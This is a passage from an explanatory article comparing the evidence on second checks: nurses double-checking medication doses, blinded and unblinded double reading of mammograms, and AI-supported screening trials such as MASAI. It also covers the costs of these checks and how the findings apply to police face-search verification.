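The other 1,577 doses did not require a second check, but nurses chose to get one for 416 of them. Those doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for the rest, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. Nearly all of these checks were primed too. A nurse who asks for help because she is unsure of a dose may get a better check than one who asks because the policy requires it. But nurses were also more likely to ask when they weren't doing two things at once, and the adjustment may not have fully removed that effect. In the raw figures, the drop was also confined to minor errors: 7.5% of doses with an optional check had a potentially moderate or serious error, compared with 6.6% of those without.

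### A check that fails and a check that never happens

The Sydney figures are evidence about primed checks and about the policy as nurses followed it. They provide almost no evidence about independent checks, because the observers saw only 43 in the whole study. The disappointing figure still matters to a hospital deciding whether to keep such a policy, because its own nurses will probably prime each other too. Clearer instructions might not change this. The Sydney policy already explained the steps in detail and included a flow chart, although some nurses may not have read it.

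Both kinds of failure can occur on the same ward. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, an observational study of staff treating simulated child emergencies, reports 29 errors that a double check could still have stopped. All 29 reached the patient. In 14 cases, the two nurses checked the faulty step together and missed the error. In the other 15, they apparently never checked that step.

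*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists reasons nurses don't do the checks as prescribed, including interruptions, heavy workloads, low perceived risk and the lack of a second nurse. Double-checking is common even where the law doesn't require it. Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson (2026), in *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines*, note that English regulations require it only for intravenous drugs and medicines that need complex calculations.

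Australian researchers who reviewed the studies published up to October 2018 found 13 that measured either errors or how often nurses did the checks. They rated only three as good, and two of those examined how double checks related to errors. One, in a Finnish hospital, found fewer errors with a second check. In the other, a simulation, 33% of pairs noticed a wrong dose, compared with 9% of single nurses, but the groups were small and handled different drugs. Few of the 13 studies distinguished independent checks from primed ones. The reviewers concluded that there was too little evidence that double checks reduce errors.

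The Institute for Safe Medication Practices' *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers* accepted that good studies were scarce but defended the judicious use of independent checks. The institute, a patient-safety organisation, was right that failing to find evidence of a benefit doesn't show there is none. But the lack of evidence also made it hard to justify requiring a second nurse to check thousands of routine doses.

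### When researchers enforced independence

A randomised trial published in March 2026 compared independent double checks with single checks. In 41 two-hour simulations, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals prepared drugs with planted errors, sometimes checking alone and sometimes in pairs. Single checks caught 66.3% of the errors and double checks caught 77.7%. After statistical adjustment, the improvement was 11%, somewhat smaller than in the raw figures.

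If two nurses each caught 66.3% of the errors independently, together they would catch

1 − (1 − 0.663)² ≈ 89%.

The second nurse therefore provided about half of the possible gain. Some of the rest was lost to loafing. In Hospital + Healthcare's *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, the trial's researchers report that nurses were 10% less likely to spot planted errors when working in pairs than when checking alone. If that applied to both nurses, the pair should still have caught 84% of the errors. The remaining six-point shortfall may have come from errors that were hard for everybody to spot, or from one nurse deferring to the other.

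The whole benefit came from experienced nurses, whose catch rate rose from 63% alone to 83% with a double check. Among nurses with less than five years' experience, the rate was 73% alone and 67% with a double check, which was no real difference after adjustment. Oddly, the junior nurses did better alone than the experienced ones, and subgroup results from a trial this size can easily be misleading. Still, the junior nurses' error detection was 26% higher when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers. That conflicts with Cymek's laboratory experiments, in which first checkers kept up their effort.

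The researchers argue for ending mandatory double checks and training nurses to check better alone. Their trial supports this for junior nurses, but for experienced nurses it supports keeping double checks, at least where a mistake could be serious, because requiring the two checks to be independent worked as supporters had hoped. However, a double check added about five minutes to each set of drugs.

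### Two radiologists and one mammogram

Breast screening is more like a face search, because experts judge difficult images and the second opinion can easily be blind. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018) followed 99,013 Dutch mammograms in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing each other's verdict, and the programme recalled the woman for tests if either radiologist found it suspicious.

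| | First reader alone | Second reader's additions |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 2,928 | 612 |
| Cancers found | 616 | 82 |
| False alarms | 2,312 | 530 |

The second reader increased the number of cancers found by 13% and the number of false alarms by 23%. Some of the extra cancers may have been less important to find. Of the invasive ones, 59% had the lowest grade, compared with 40% of the invasive cancers the first reader found, and some slow-growing cancers would never have harmed the patient.

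The count of 82 cancers may also overstate what the second reader added. Coolen and colleagues point out that radiologists might read differently without a colleague to catch what they miss. If the first readers were slightly less careful because someone else would look, a radiologist working alone would have found some of the 82.

### Seeing the first opinion

In English breast cancer screening, a third reader or a group settles disagreements between the first two readers. Some centres hide the first reader's opinion from the second, and their software displays only the word "Entered". In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) used records of 1.1 million women to compare hiding the first opinion with showing it.

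When the first reader wanted to recall a woman, second readers disagreed 38.6% of the time if they couldn't see that decision and 33.0% of the time if they could. Seeing the decision therefore made them more likely to follow it, but they didn't approve it automatically. When the first reader in England saw nothing suspicious, hiding that opinion made almost no difference to the second reader's decision.

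After disagreements were settled, 22.1% of recalled women had cancer where the second reading was blind and 20.6% where it wasn't. The number of cancers found per thousand women was about the same. Part of the difference probably isn't due to blinding, because first readers at the blind centres also recalled fewer women, even though they made their decisions before there was a second opinion to see.

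Cooper and colleagues also summarise a Dutch comparison in which blind double reading found 83% of cancers and reading with the first opinion visible found 76%. False alarms rose from 2.2% to 2.6% of women. The effect of copying the first opinion depends on what happens when the two people disagree. In the Dutch programme, where one suspicious reader was enough for a recall, a second reader who deferred to a colleague's "normal" could miss a cancer. In England, a second reader who copies a recall prevents the case from going to a third reader. Under the AI Act's rule, an officer who copies a colleague's confirmation removes the last required check.

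Second readers also seem to be influenced by who gave the first opinion. In Scottish breast screening, the second reader starts without seeing the first reader's verdict or name but may look them up. In *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023) examined 83,265 cases and found that second readers agreed more with colleagues more experienced than themselves. Pairs that agreed more did not find measurably fewer cancers. But the study had only 11 readers, and the records did not show who had looked up the first verdict.

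### When an AI does part of the reading

The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether every mammogram still needs two radiologists once an AI system has examined it. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard double reading or to reading with AI. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

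Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the raw counts. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

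| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms | 1.5% | 1.4% |

Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. That is a drop from two readings per woman to about 1.1, so roughly one mammogram in eight still had a second reader.

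ecancer reports a 12% reduction in interval cancers, but chance could easily explain a difference of 82 against 93. The trial's main finding is that AI-supported reading was not meaningfully worse by this measure. The improvement in the share of cancers found is statistically significant but harder to interpret. Two random groups of this size should have had about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. The AI must have helped find some cancers that would otherwise have surfaced years later, or never. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* takes the encouraging view, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

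MASAI therefore shows that a programme can drop the second radiologist for most images without losing accuracy, provided a good AI system sorts the images and helps the remaining radiologist. It doesn't show what the second radiologist added for images with a score of 10, because two radiologists read all of those. To find out, researchers would have to assign some of these images to one radiologist and some to two, with the AI's help in both groups.

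The MASAI trial has limited relevance to police face searches because it removed the second reader only from mammograms that the AI rated less suspicious. In a face search, the software has picked out every candidate an officer sees, so each one is more like a mammogram with the top score of 10. The trial supports spending less human effort on cases that software has cleared, which the AI Act already doesn't require anyone to verify.

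Sorting also depends on the software missing few cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that the version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87% of the screen-detected cancers in an archive of mammograms. Only one radiologist would have read the mammograms for the other 13%. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5%.

Other researchers have added AI without removing a human reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, so it could not influence their opinions. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the case went to a consensus meeting even when both radiologists had cleared it. This arrangement also did better than conventional reading.

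England began a larger trial on 23 November 2026. According to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026), it will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years and cost £10 million.

### What one prevented error costs

The staff cost of preventing one error is the cost of a second check divided by the number of errors it prevents per case. In Sydney, a second check on a drug that didn't go into a vein took 5.5 minutes of the checking nurse's time. At A$55.21 an hour, that is A$5.06. Optional checks went with 7.7 fewer errors per 100 doses, so if the checks caused the difference, each prevented error cost

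A$5.06 / 0.077 ≈ A$66.

That is cheap if the error could have harmed a child, but most of these errors were minor. The required checks cost the hospital an estimated A$7,344 a day, or about A$2.7 million a year, for the time of the nurses doing the checking. They produced no measurable reduction in errors, so a meaningful cost per prevented error can't be calculated.

The cost of preventing one error rises quickly when errors are rare. In a trial on Australian geriatric wards, published in 1992, nurses made 2.98 recorded errors per 1,000 doses when checking alone and 2.12 when checking in pairs. At the Sydney cost per check, preventing one error would cost almost A$5,900. The true cost was probably lower, because the trial relied partly on staff reporting their own mistakes and missed many errors as a result.

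Coolen and colleagues put the total cost of a breast screening examination in 2014 at €66, with less than 10% going to the radiologists. If the two readers cost the same, the second cost at most €3.30 per examination. Reading 99,013 mammograms a second time therefore cost at most about €327,000, or €4,000 for each of the 82 extra cancers found. This estimate leaves out the cost of tests for the 530 women with false alarms, and the worry they went through.

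### From the hospital to the face search

The cost of stopping a false match with a second check varies widely between kinds of face search. In the earlier example with 900 false alerts in 1,000, the second officer spends 15 hours on 180 confirmed matches and stops 81 false ones. That is 11 minutes per false match, or about A$10 at the Sydney nurses' hourly cost. If only 0.56% of alerts are false, as in London in 2025, the second officer has to review about 1,800 matches to stop one false one. At five minutes each, that would take about 150 hours and cost A$8,200. Officers usually judge live alerts much faster, but even at 15 seconds each it would take more than seven hours. Preventing an innocent person's arrest may well be worth that price, though preventing a brief stop in the street may not be.

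Radiologists get far more practice than most face verifiers. Dutch radiologists each read at least 10,000 mammograms a year, and English readers must read at least 5,000. The whole Dutch police team gets about a thousand suitable domestic images in a busy year. A large caseload can also dull attention. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes German radiologists reading hundreds of images a week, most of them without cancer. The screening results show that second readers can still find things under those conditions, but these readers are specialists, and most police forces have no equivalent.

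Time pressure also differs. Radiologists can work through a batch of images with nobody waiting. In Sydney, nurses were interrupted during 39% of the doses that required a double check. An officer searching stored photographs can work much like a radiologist, but one who gets a live alert at a railway station has less time and is closer to the nurse.

Screening programmes also learn a lot about their mistakes. A biopsy usually settles whether a suspicious patch was cancer, and cancers diagnosed between screenings reveal many of the cases that both readers missed. In the Dutch programme, a supervising radiologist met every six weeks with the staff who take the mammograms to review all the recall decisions. Police have no equivalent way to discover missed matches, so their verifiers may improve less with experience than radiologists do.

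Independent checks are easier to arrange for face searches than for drugs on a hospital ward. Two nurses usually stand over the same syringe and have to keep themselves from mentioning the dose, which nurses in Sydney almost never managed. Two officers can work at separate screens, and their software can hide the first verdict by showing "Entered" in its place, as happens in English breast screening. The software can't stop one officer from telling the other the verdict in person.
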